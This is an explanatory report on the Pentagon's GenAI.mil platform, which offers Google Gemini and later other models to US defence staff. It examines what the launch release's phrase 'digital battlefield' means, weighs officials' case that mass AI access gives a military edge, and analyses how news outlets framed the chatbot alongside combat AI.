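# Hegseth, GenAI.mil and the "digital battlefield"

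## What GenAI.mil is and where the phrase "digital battlefield" comes from

GenAI.mil is a website where people who work for the US military can use commercial artificial intelligence (AI) models, the kind of software behind public chatbots. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon) opened the site on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the launch in a video and told the workforce by email to start using the site immediately. That day the department's AI office, then the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), published a press release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). One sentence in it forecast a culture change that would "dominate the digital battlefield for years to come". The release does not define "digital battlefield", and news outlets credited the phrase to different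 speakers.

### Access, data rules and training

The site is open to about three million uniformed personnel, civil servants and contractors, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel, using Google's Gemini*. The CDAO wrote on launch day that AI had "now reached all desktops in the Pentagon" and on bases around the world. But Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the office, said at a conference that morning that everyone would have it by the end of the week.

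GenAI.mil users need a common access card, the Pentagon's standard identity card, and a connection to the department's nonclassified network, according to Lopez (2025) in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. When a pop-up first invited employees to try the site, some mistook it for a cybersecurity test. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) also requires Marines to use government-issued equipment, so they can't use a personal phone.

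Gemini for Government combines Google's AI models, a search tool for an organisation's own files, and "agentic" software, which carries out several steps of a task by itself. All of it runs on Google computers that the government has cleared for sensitive work. Google Cloud (2025) suggested that employees could use it to summarise policy handbooks, generate compliance checklists, pull key terms out of statements of work, and write risk assessments for operational planning. The last of these is the closest to military operations. The company also promised never to train its public models on the Pentagon's data.

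By late January 2026 a Marine could chat with the model, upload PDF, Word and plain-text files, and ask for "deep research", in which the model runs a series of searches and writes up the results. The site also offered retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the user's documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Web grounding works in much the same way with results from Google Search. The CDAO said the search step would "ensure outputs are reliable". The Marine Corps was more careful, warning that generative AI tools can give inaccurate, biased or incomplete answers and making users accountable for whatever they produce with them. The Marine Corps' account is more credible, because retrieval reduces invented answers but a model can still misread the passage it is given.

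Two terms in the release describe what users may type in. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that officials may share only under set rules. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the Pentagon's cloud security level for its more sensitive unclassified data. Neither covers classified material, so users may not enter most war plans or intelligence reports. The Marine Corps also bars personally identifiable information and protected health information. A Marine Corps clerk could ask Gemini to draft a checklist for new arrivals (personnel onboarding is one of Google's suggested uses) but could not paste in a newcomer's Social Security number. A green banner at the top of the page reminds users of these limits.

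In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, then the AI office's acting second-in-command, described a plan to extend the site to IL6 and IL7, the next levels up. Anyone with an access card, including contractors, would be able to use the added models.

Training is free to all employees. The site has self-help lessons, and Google Cloud runs regular sessions and office hours with the Pentagon's AI office. A Navy memorandum of January 2026 made GenAI.mil the required generative-AI platform for CUI and IL5 work and gave commands until 30 April to switch, Military Times (2026) reported. The Marine Corps also moved its general-purpose chatbot use to the site and announced the end of NIPRGPT, an earlier military chatbot, though Marines may keep using other approved tools such as CamoGPT. NIPRGPT's founder, Collen Roller, hoped the new site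 would "lower the barrier of entry" to commercial models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*.

### Dates and names

The main events run as follows.

- **July 2025.** Google announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for its AI tools, a deal that Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* recalled at the launch.
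- **14 August 2025.** Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Michael's research and engineering office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).
- **5 September 2025.** President Donald Trump signed an order allowing the Pentagon to call itself the Department of War.
- **9 December 2025.** The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil.
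- **January 2026.** Hegseth spoke at the rocket company SpaceX, and the Pentagon announced a six-page AI strategy with seven lead projects. NewsNation and other outlets ran reports on AI in future wars.
- **31 August 2026.** OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the site, which by September had drawn more than two million users in one week, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.
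- **13 November 2026.** The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office.

"Secretary of War" and "Defense Secretary" refer to the same person, and the "War Department" is the Department of Defense. The White House's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) permits "Department of War" and "Secretary of War" as secondary titles in official correspondence, public communications and ceremonies, but the names in statute stay in force until Congress changes them. The House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 in July 2026 for a defense bill that would change the statutory names, as Freking (2026) reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*. A Senate committee has advanced a similar provision, but neither had become law by late November.

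Trump said he favored the older name, Department of War, because it shows a readiness to fight and win wars, "not just to defend". In October 2026, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, made a broader case for putting the name into law. "Words define the mission, and the mission drives everything else," he wrote, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026). By that reasoning, the wording of a Pentagon announcement is part of the policy, so it is fair to read the GenAI.mil release closely.

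The AI office changed its name for a similar reason. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The office followed in November. Its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "decisive military superiority across every domain" in the announcement, which Newsroom America published as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name does not reflect a technical advance. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would exceed human abilities. The office told partners that existing programmes would continue without interruption.

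### Who wrote the sentence

The phrase "digital battlefield" appears in the third paragraph of the launch release, outside any quotation. The release has no named author, so the phrase is attributable to the office that published it. The release quotes two officials, Michael and Hegseth. Hegseth's remarks are about pushing "all of our chips in" on AI as a fighting force, and about efficiency.

The CDAO wrote that Gemini for Government "ushers in an AI-driven culture change that will dominate the digital battlefield". Taken literally, this is a claim about people and organisations: the software would bring new working habits across the department, and those habits would give the United States the upper hand. The literal reading has limits, because a culture can dominate a battlefield only in a loose sense, and the next sentence puts Gemini's power "directly into the hands of the world's most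 dominant fighting force". Still, the CDAO does not credit Gemini with winning battles anywhere in the release.

Reporters took the phrase in different ways. Adams, who covers the Pentagon for the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, credited it to the Pentagon, as did Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Both ran the same sentence word for word, so they count as one reading. The CDAO wrote that Gemini brings the change about, but their slightly softer version is that the whole platform "is designed to" do so. An editorial in the trade magazine Defense and Munitions presented the forecast as something GenAI.mil "promises".

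Gizmodo's *Pete Hegseth Chooses Google Gemini to Lead the First Front* was the least accurate about the phrase's source, attributing it to "Hegseth's bluster". That attribution is wrong but understandable, because Hegseth runs the department, the release quotes him, and his video had its own line about the future of American warfare. Axios, Breaking Defense and Lopez all quoted him on launch day or the day after, but their quotes do not include the phrase.

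None of these launch reports quotes Hegseth himself saying "digital battlefield". The extracts they print from his video are about research, formatting documents and analysing imagery, and those from his email are about efficiency and daily habits. The closest he came was a remark a few days before the launch, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*. After praising what AI does for "the speed of sensing", he added, "Everything we do on the modern battlefield is critical." He was talking about sensors and autonomous systems. He may well have used the phrase "digital battlefield" at some point, since reporters printed only parts of the video and the email, and he has spoken about AI since, at SpaceX among other places. But anyone who attributes the release's sentence to him needs a source other than the launch coverage.

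### What "digital battlefield" could mean

The most literal reading of "digital battlefield" is cyber and information operations: breaking into computer networks, defending them, and spreading or countering propaganda online. Breaking Defense filed its launch story under "Networks & Digital Warfare" and illustrated it with a photograph of an Air National Guard cyber operator monitoring attacks in an exercise. Lopez reported that when a user asked the new tool how it would help the department, its answer included auditing computer code for security. But the release barely supports this reading. It doesn't mention hacking, network defence or propaganda, and it discusses security only as the protection of the Pentagon's own data.

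Or the office may have meant physical combat that commanders direct with software that combines sensor data, helps identify targets and passes on orders. The best known of the Pentagon's systems of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which Vincent describes as the department's flagship AI platform for command and control and "battlefield awareness". Some of the release fits this reading. Its closing paragraph includes the phrase "every warfighter wields frontier AI as a force multiplier", meaning something that lets the same number of troops achieve more. Michael also said in the days around the launch that he wanted AI for intelligence analysis, logistics planning and combat simulations.

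But those were hopes for later. The functions the CDAO described were conversation, document retrieval and web search, on a network that cannot hold classified data. Combat vocabulary is also weak evidence in a Pentagon text. Hegseth's "battle rhythm" is ordinary staff jargon for a headquarters' cycle of meetings and reports.

The remaining reading is that "battlefield" is a metaphor for competition between states to adopt AI, and most of the release supports it. The opening paragraph sets out the aim of an "AI-first" workforce and ties the launch to the White House's AI Action Plan, announced earlier in 2025. In the paragraph after the disputed sentence, Michael refers to a "global race for AI dominance" and a "new frontier" to dominate. The release ends with a reference to the United States as "the global leader in AI". "Dominate", "dominant" and "dominance" occur six times in the eight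 paragraphs. Outside the disputed sentence, only two of those uses (the "fighting force" and "operational dominance") are obviously about the military.

The wording also fits this reading, since mass adoption is supposed to produce a culture change, and "for years to come" suits a long rivalry better than a battle. The office's recent history fits too. The Congressional Research Service records that Feinberg's August 2025 memo, which put the CDAO under Michael, gave the plan's directive to "drive AI adoption" as its purpose.

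The wording therefore supports adoption by a fair margin over combat, with cyber operations far behind. Combat is still possible, because a press office thinking only of workplace software could have used plainer words, and "battlefield" suggests fighting whether or not the writers had a particular fight in mind. The intended meaning also affects what evidence could count against the forecast. User numbers and comparisons with rival states are relevant if the office meant adoption, but if it meant combat, the relevant evidence is whether anyone has used GenAI.mil to find a target or direct a unit, and widespread use for drafting memos would prove nothing.

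## The Pentagon's case that GenAI.mil gives the United States a military edge

Pentagon officials argued that office adoption of AI would lead to an advantage in combat. They reasoned that if everyone in the department uses AI, the department will learn faster than its rivals and so outfight them. Hegseth and Michael made this case in pieces between December 2025 and May 2026, in a video, an email, a speech, a strategy memo and several public appearances. Together, the pieces make a better argument than the slogans suggest.

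### The launch statements

In his launch video, Hegseth gave competition as the reason for GenAI.mil. Adversaries were advancing along with the technology, he said in footage quoted at length in Fox Business' *Pentagon launches military AI platform powered by Google Gemini for defense operations*, and the department was "not sitting idly by". It was putting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, "directly into the hands of every American warrior". He said users could conduct deep research, format documents, and analyse video or imagery "at unprecedented speed" at the click of a button. Any office does research and formatting, and only the image analysis has an obvious military use, so the video's claim about warfare depends heavily on it.

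Hegseth also promised a force "more lethal than ever before". He was describing the Pentagon's wider effort to field new technology, which he said would continue after the launch, and did not say that Gemini itself makes troops deadlier. He did link GenAI.mil to victory, saying that America would lead by "revolutionizing the way we win" and that "that's why" the department was launching the site, according to DeCamp's *Hegseth Says AI Is the ‘Future of American Warfare’*.

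His message to staff the same day was more practical. He called the launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption" and named writing, asking questions, research and formatting as uses. He wanted AI to be a "teammate", which suggests a colleague people consult every day, unlike most office software, which they open for a particular job. In the email, quoted by Lopez, he also made a military claim: "By mastering this tool, we will outpace our adversaries." The signed memo, quoted by Adams (2025), had a still broader one: "Victory belongs to those who embrace real innovation." Neither claim comes with an explanation of how better drafting and research would lead to victory, and Michael's remarks are more useful on that point.

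His best-known lines are the least informative. In the launch release he said there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI dominance and called AI "America's next Manifest Destiny". Manifest Destiny was the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to expand across North America, and Americans used it to justify taking land from Native Americans and Mexico. With that comparison he expressed confidence that America will lead but gave no grounds for it. The remark about second place is more informative. If coming second is worth nothing, almost any delay is more dangerous than almost any mistake, and much of the later strategy follows from that.

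Michael argued more carefully to specialist audiences. On 6 December, at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting in California of officials, officers and defence companies, he said that a department of three million people was "vastly under utilizing" AI compared with the general public, according to the transcript of the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). Two days later he told reporters that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and that the Pentagon was "just catching up", according to DefenseScoop's *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (2025). This is a good argument for moving quickly, because private investors have already paid for the research and the department gets nothing from it until its people use the results.

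He sorted the uses into three layers. The enterprise layer covers how any large organisation would use AI to save time. The intelligence layer is analysis, and he pointed out that the United States collects satellite intelligence that nobody examines. His warfighting layer included logistics, modelling, simulation and, at the Reagan forum, targeting. He said the tools were meant to increase "the human context window". A model's context window is the amount of material it can take in at once, so he meant that a commander with AI could consider more information than one person can hold in mind.

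GenAI.mil was the start of this plan. At a launch-day conference, Michael said three million people would begin "innovating, using, building" with the unclassified version, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). He said they would ask what else they could use, and the department would then bring AI to higher classification levels.

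### The SpaceX speech

Hegseth discussed the same plan on 12 January 2026 at Starbase, the Texas site of Elon Musk's SpaceX. "In modern warfare, the fastest innovator and iterator will be the winner," he said, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He said the United States had been running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race".

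He announced that Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, would join Gemini on GenAI.mil later that month, though it did not arrive until the end of August. He added that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. The second promise matters more to the military case because the claim of an edge in combat depended on AI reaching networks that could hold classified data, which GenAI.mil could not.

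Much of the speech was about data. Hegseth argued that an AI system is only as good as its data, and that two decades of military and intelligence operations had given the United States records no other military could replicate. He said too many of these records sat in separate databases where operators and engineers could not see them. He ordered every service to send the AI office a catalogue of its data within 30 days. Anyone who refused a request for data would have to answer to Michael, and persistent offenders could lose their jobs or their funding. Newsday (2026) noted that the order extended to intelligence databases.

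This is one of the few places where an official explained why AI should help the United States more than a rival with a similar model. If two armed forces have equally good software, the one with better records should get more useful answers. But the United States spent most of those two decades fighting insurgents and terrorist groups. Michael had told reporters in December that the weapons and systems needed now are "dramatically different" from those of the Global War on Terror, because China is a far more sophisticated opponent. Records of how supplies moved or equipment broke down may apply well to a conflict with China, but records of how a lightly armed enemy behaved probably will not.

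Hegseth drew most attention with an attack on suppliers: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He defined responsible AI as truthful software that the department uses securely and within the law, and promised that Pentagon AI would "not be woke". His remarks combined two complaints. The first, about accuracy, is that a model's makers may have tuned its answers to suit their politics. The second is that a company's terms of use may forbid certain military work, which raises the question of who decides how the military uses AI.

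The complaint about terms of use is the more serious of the two. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, reported that Hegseth meant Anthropic, which wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance. In April 2026, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Anthropic's chief executive should not have "sole decision-making over what we do". There is a reasonable case for this, since elected governments answer to voters for how they fight and companies don't. But by breaking with Anthropic, Hegseth put at risk the access to leading models that he had just promised. Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model the Pentagon allowed on its classified network, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026).

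Hegseth also said the United States would not win "by sprinkling AI onto old tactics like digital pixie dust" and would have to find entirely new ways of fighting. He promised quarterly exercises in which units would fight each other using AI-coordinated swarms and AI agents for cyber defence. By his own standard, a chatbot that helps people do their existing jobs faster is at most a first step towards new ways of fighting.

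### The January 2026 strategy

The speech also launched the January 2026 AI strategy, a memo to senior leaders. Hegseth signed it on 9 January, and the Department of War (2026) announced it three days later. He directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described the change as a race. The memo sorts its seven "Pace-Setting Projects" into the layers Michael described in December.

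| Area | Project | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | Develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Build better combat simulations faster, and feed their lessons back to developers and units |
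| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrent postures with changing pressure on an adversary, with results that commanders can interpret |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Give all three million personnel the leading American models, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | Work out a standard way to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

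Each project has one leader, who reports every month to Deputy Secretary Feinberg and to Michael. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration to real users within six months, and he told every service, command and agency to choose at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The AI office must also give the rest of the department access to the data, models, computing power and other resources that the seven projects unlock. This sharing is the main way the strategy connects GenAI.mil to combat, because people experimenting on the site and the separate teams building combat tools use the same resources.

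The rest of the memo is mostly about speed. New models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a main criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use." The AI office is to measure how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions, and each system's continued funding will depend largely on the results. Usage is far easier to measure than effect on a mission, so a popular tool could do well under this rule without making any unit more effective.

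Hegseth's boldest judgement in the memo is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. He repeated the point at SpaceX, but did not estimate either risk there or in the memo. His conclusion is easiest to defend if rivals are close behind or already ahead. Yet he writes in the memo of building on an American lead, and Michael had told the Reagan forum that the United States was ahead in AI "for a lot of reasons". A larger lead would give the Pentagon more time to make its systems reliable.

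The policy differed less from earlier strategies than the language implied. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) described it as the department's third such strategy in four years and found that it had much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 version, which also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models. The new memo is far more specific about how to do this but does not mention ethics.

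### The argument as premises

Put together, the statements amount to the following argument.

1. AI speeds up military work.
2. Speed decides wars.
3. Rivals are adopting AI.
4. Giving everyone access is the quickest way for a military to learn to use it.
5. So mass access to AI is a military advantage.

Officials argued that AI speeds up military work, and they later gave examples. The best came from a Pentagon official who spoke to the Washington Examiner in May 2026. The official said the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write corps- and division-level operations orders for Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. Operations orders tell units what to do, so they are much closer to fighting than a personnel checklist is. But the official was anonymous and did not say how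 good the orders were or whether the corps had changed anything else in how it wrote them.

Other claims had less evidence behind them. In February 2026, the Department of War asserted in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that adoption was "already accelerating operational tempo". The announcement's figures, one million users and 100% uptime, show that people visited the site and that it worked, but they don't measure the tempo of operations.

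Officials mostly assumed that speed decides wars. "Speed wins," Hegseth wrote in the strategy, and Michael said in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, came closest to giving a reason. At the Reagan forum he said he wanted AI to help him decide faster, so that he could put the right weapon on the right target and lose fewer people and less equipment. He also wanted it to deceive or destroy the enemy's sensors, which would make the enemy's weapons ineffective. His argument is more persuasive than the slogans because it explains what faster decisions would achieve. It is also more demanding, since he wanted the best decisions as well as quick ones.

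Officials also use "speed" in two senses. In the strategy, it mainly means how fast the department buys, installs and updates software. In Paparo's remarks, and in Hegseth's Senate testimony about responding faster than any adversary, it means how fast forces act in a fight. A military could install every new model within 30 days and still be slow to make decisions under fire. Officials did not argue that adopting software faster makes forces act faster.

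They made a fuller case that rivals are adopting AI. Michael told the Reagan forum that Chinese leaders can make a technology a national priority by decree, connect their data sets faster than Americans can, and put more people on AI research. He added that adversaries follow "no rules", and referred to hackers who had used AI agents in an attack involving an American AI company. On the same panel Horacio Rozanski, who runs the defence contractor Booz Allen, said that China's particular strength was adoption. He noted that developers had built more new models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on any other model. His firm profits when the Pentagon buys AI, but the observation is fair. None of this shows that China has given chatbots to its whole military workforce. It is a reason for the United States to take military AI seriously, but it doesn't settle whether mass access is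 the right response.

Michael argued that mass access is the quickest way to learn by comparing AI to touchscreen phones. When the phones first appeared, he said, people wondered where the keyboard had gone, and they learned by using them, GovCIO Media & Research reported. At SpaceX, Hegseth said that an Army captain, Drennan Greene, had emailed him that weekend with a detailed plan for using AI in his unit. Hegseth took this as proof that good ideas can come from anyone. The reasoning behind both remarks is sensible, because nobody at headquarters knows which of three million jobs AI could improve, and the people who do those jobs are well placed to find out.

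However, neither man compared this approach with the alternatives, including one that Michael himself described. He praised Paparo's command as among the department's premier users of AI, and said his office took what the command learned "to other places". Letting one motivated unit go first and then spreading its lessons is an older method. It may be slower than opening the site to everyone, but it may also produce better lessons, because a unit with an urgent problem can tell whether a tool has solved it.

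Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on two more claims. The first is that the United States will gain more from AI than its rivals will. Officials argued for this by citing American companies, capital markets and operational data. The second, which they assumed without argument, is that practice with a general chatbot will make people better at intelligence work and combat. The Department of War (2026) reported that in May 2026 Michael called the warfighting layer the most important of the three and said that AI use in the department had grown from about 80,000 people to 1.5 million in a year. That growth is impressive, but it is little evidence that the skills transfer. Rozanski, who supports rapid adoption, had already warned that handing a language model to the Indo-Pacific command and asking for a new military doctrine would produce something "entertaining as opposed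 to useful". He said the value would come from applications that people build on top of the models.

### Probasco's argument

The most convincing case for GenAI.mil came from outside the Pentagon and was more modest than the Pentagon's own. Emelia Probasco is a Navy veteran and former Pentagon official who studies military AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She told Fox News in December 2025 that the site was a "critical first step" and that she expected it to have a big impact on the department's everyday work.

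Probasco also argued that GenAI.mil improves security. Before the launch, she said, staff either used less capable tools or went to their home computers, which the rules forbid but which was "probably happening". An approved site gives them a good model in a more secure environment. Probasco did not say how many people had broken the rules, but some plausibly did, given how widely the public was using chatbots by then. This benefit does not depend on whether speed wins wars or on what China does.

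Probasco also gave a better account of learning than Michael's story about phones. She said people need somewhere safe to discover what the tools are good for "and what they're not good for", and they need to do it before a conflict starts. Hegseth's email equates mastery with frequent use, but Probasco's view of it includes knowing when to distrust a tool's answer, which matters much more in a headquarters at war than in an office drafting a memo.

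Probasco agreed with officials that the United States and China are in a kind of race to work out how to adopt AI, and said there was "lots of evidence" that China was experimenting rapidly in every area of warfare. She cited Chinese efforts to pick out individuals for espionage and to mount more sophisticated cyberattacks, which she contrasted with using a chatbot. She did not think GenAI.mil "fully changes war", and said help with talking points would not win a war. The more sophisticated systems that could give the United States an advantage had been in development for years, she said, but she did not expect the Pentagon to announce them publicly or open them to everyone.

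## How NewsNation, Newsmax and foreign outlets presented AI in war

Probasco distinguished the chatbot from the more sophisticated systems that could give the United States an advantage in combat. Much of the news coverage conflated the two, mostly through the choice of pictures and the order of topics. Media researchers call this framing, the use of words, images and comparisons to shape how an audience understands an event. Reporters rarely wrote that anyone would fight with GenAI.mil, but they often gave their audiences reason to assume it.

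### Koppell's reports and the Fort Carson drills

Jackie Koppell is a national correspondent for the cable channel NewsNation and the Washington political news outlet The Hill, both owned by Nexstar. On 11 January 2026 The Hill published her article *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the future of war*, which opens with the Pentagon's new AI platform, GenAI.mil, and its partnership with Google. The platform had opened a month earlier and was prominent news about AI in the military, so it was a natural place to start. But readers who see it directly beneath that headline will probably assume that a website for three million employees is part of the future of war.

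Koppell made a video for the same two outlets called *AI Warfare*, with "Drones, Data And Self-Driving Tanks" in its subtitle. It shows Koppell at Fort Carson, an Army base in Colorado, where troops fired live ammunition from a howitzer. The 4th Infantry Division was running Ivy Sting, a series of exercises with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's software programme for directing units and weapons in combat. The video also features Michael, speaking at the Pentagon about the strategic advantages of AI, and two companies: Forterra, which works on self-driving vehicles, and Blue Water Autonomy, which works on autonomous ships.

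The Hill's summary of the video does not mention GenAI.mil. The only obvious connection is Michael, who oversees the office behind the site. Someone who had seen the launch news could easily associate the chatbot with the howitzer. That association may not have been deliberate, since "AI" is the ordinary word for both a language model that drafts memos and software that helps a commander direct artillery, and a reporter covering AI in war will encounter both.

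In promoting the video, The Hill wrote that the new software makes traditional hardware "more accurate and more lethal" and reduces commanders' "cognitive load", the amount they have to keep in mind at once, when they decide where to move troops and equipment. It added that machines, unlike people, can process information without getting tired. That is true, but they can also keep repeating the same mistake. A live-fire drill could test the claim about accuracy if the Army compared how often crews hit the right target with and without the software. Footage of a howitzer firing doesn't show whether the software made it more accurate.

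The Hill was more specific about China than most outlets, calling it "perhaps our fiercest competitor" in AI and saying the Chinese were years ahead in manufacturing, especially of drones. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, because a country that is behind in building drones needs factories and suppliers, which better command software would not provide, let alone a chatbot. The summary ends with the hope that the new technology will help prevent war. That is the usual argument for deterrence, and it is sound if rivals can see that the technology works. The summary names a Pentagon official, an Army division and two autonomy companies, all of which have an interest in the military adopting more AI.

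NewsNation also published an undated written report on Ivy Sting 3, the third exercise in the series. Its headline, *Inside the AI transformation making the Army more lethal*, and its second paragraph both present the increase in lethality as a fact. The officers it interviewed were more careful. Major General Pat Ellis, who commands the division, said he could now do his job from anywhere on the battlefield, and that "hopefully" this would help the brigades under him become more effective and more lethal. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, one of the leaders overseeing NGC2, talked about using AI to bring together the data that the Army produces every day. Lieutenant Aidan O'Dowd, who had used the software, looked forward to saying in 20 years that his team had been the first, "if this is successful".

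NewsNation wrote, without naming a source, that the Army once needed hours or even days to issue a strike order and can now do it in minutes or seconds. The range is so wide that readers learn very little about how much faster the process has become. A drop from two hours to ten minutes would make it 12 times as fast, while a drop from one day to one second would make it 86,400 times as fast.

It is also unclear which part of the process got faster. Before a crew fires, someone has to spot a target, confirm what it is, choose a weapon, check for civilians and friendly troops nearby, get a commander's approval and send the order. Software that replaces phone calls and retyping could cut the time needed to send the order to seconds without speeding up the checks. It could also speed up the checks, which would be a bigger and riskier change. NewsNation did not discuss who approves a strike or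 what happens when the software is wrong.

Ellis's comments on Ukraine were more ambiguous than the surrounding talk of speed. He described the pace of the fighting there as "really fast, really adaptive", but also observed that the front lines had become more static. Both can be true, because armies in Ukraine have changed their drones and jamming quickly while gaining little ground. The lesson would then be that a military must adapt its equipment quickly, which is different from issuing strike orders in seconds. Ellis's argument for speed was a prediction that American forces may face other kinds of fights in which they will have to move very fast.

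In its only sentence on China and Russia, NewsNation reported that both are "layering AI into their military operations", but it gave no example of what either has done. It also reported that military leaders believe excitement over new technology has helped recruiting, and noted that the Army had met its 2025 goal of 61,000 recruits six months before the report. O'Dowd described his team as the first to use this software, so the software is very unlikely to have attracted those recruits, though other new equipment might have.

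The report does not name GenAI.mil or Hegseth. The Nexstar coverage presented a chatbot launch, live artillery and near-instant strike orders to much the same audience, but neither the video's summary nor the Ivy Sting article links the exercises to the chatbot.

Television outlets with no connection to Nexstar did something similar. In May 2026, Good Morning America quoted an interviewee who said AI might tell a commander which aircraft or artillery were within range of a target and recommend which should strike. The next paragraph covered the Pentagon's new agreements with seven technology companies, and the one after that covered how many people had used GenAI.mil, "the department's own AI platform". Each statement may be accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that all those users were getting advice on what to hit. This arrangement is more misleading than NewsNation's, which left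 out GenAI.mil, because it puts the two subjects so close together.

### Fox Business and the conservative press

Fox Business reported the launch first, in a story of 9 December 2025 marked "EXCLUSIVE", but had little information that its competitors lacked. It wrote that it had "obtained" Hegseth's video, a word reporters often use for leaked material. The video was almost certainly not leaked, because it is credited to the Department of War and Hegseth posted the same footage on X that day. The story quotes Hegseth, Michael and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but no critic or independent expert.

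Pichai described the product more plainly than either official. He said personnel would get the same AI that businesses use "to drive administrative efficiency and greater business productivity". He was describing office work, even though his company supplies the software and he had good reason to make it sound impressive. Fox Business placed his statement below Hegseth's lines about American warriors and a more lethal force, under a headline about a "military AI platform" for "defense operations". One caption also gives the number of users as three million "military personnel", although the figure in Pichai's statement includes civilians.

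Fox News then led its AI newsletter with the story, labelled it "WAR WIRED" and cut it to two sentences. These kept the description of the site as "military-focused" and Hegseth's promise to revolutionise "the way we win", but omitted Pichai's remark about administration. Fox News also interviewed Probasco that month, so its audience could find a more modest account too.

Other conservative outlets did little reporting of their own. The Blaze's *'America's next Manifest Destiny'* (2025), which takes its headline from Michael, consists mostly of quotations from the video and the press release and presents the launch as a way to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Western Journal's *Pete Hegseth Announces New Military Platform* is a reprint from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service that gives its articles free to publishers with large audiences. When the foundation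 asked the Pentagon for comment, it was referred to the press release.

The Daily Wire asked the Pentagon whether the rollout came under Google's July contract with the department. This was a more useful question, because an answer would have helped readers judge what the site cost. The department did not immediately respond.

The Daily Caller's article ends with a remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council. He told CNBC in November that AI was making workers so productive that companies did not necessarily have to hire new graduates. His remark is the article's only claim about something AI has already done, and it concerns civilian employment.

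None of the Fox Business, Blaze and Western Journal stories includes the phrase "digital battlefield", which is surprising because these outlets were sympathetic to Hegseth and the phrase suited their theme. They also left out a sentence in the Department of War release that connected the site with "reviving the warrior ethos" and re-establishing deterrence. Their writers most likely looked mainly for quotations from well-known people, and neither passage was attributed to one.

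At least one right-wing outlet objected to the choice of Google as supplier. The New American's *Pentagon Integrates Google's Gemini Into New Military AI Platform* described the company as one of Silicon Valley's most controversial and recalled years of scrutiny over censorship and surveillance. But it accepted the Pentagon's account of the software's purpose, writing that the launch marked "a decisive shift" in how Trump's defence leadership "wages war". No article or clip about GenAI.mil by Newsmax, another conservative outlet, seems to be findable online.

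Some outlets covered the same launch as a story about workplace software, and reporters had the facts to do so from the first day. Axios also used Hegseth's line about the future of American warfare, but it explained the launch's importance as one of the first mass deployments of a commercial generative AI tool across the entire Pentagon, and wrote that employees could use it "on their work computers". 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* reported his claims and described the site as a chatbot interface for sensitive but unclassified data.

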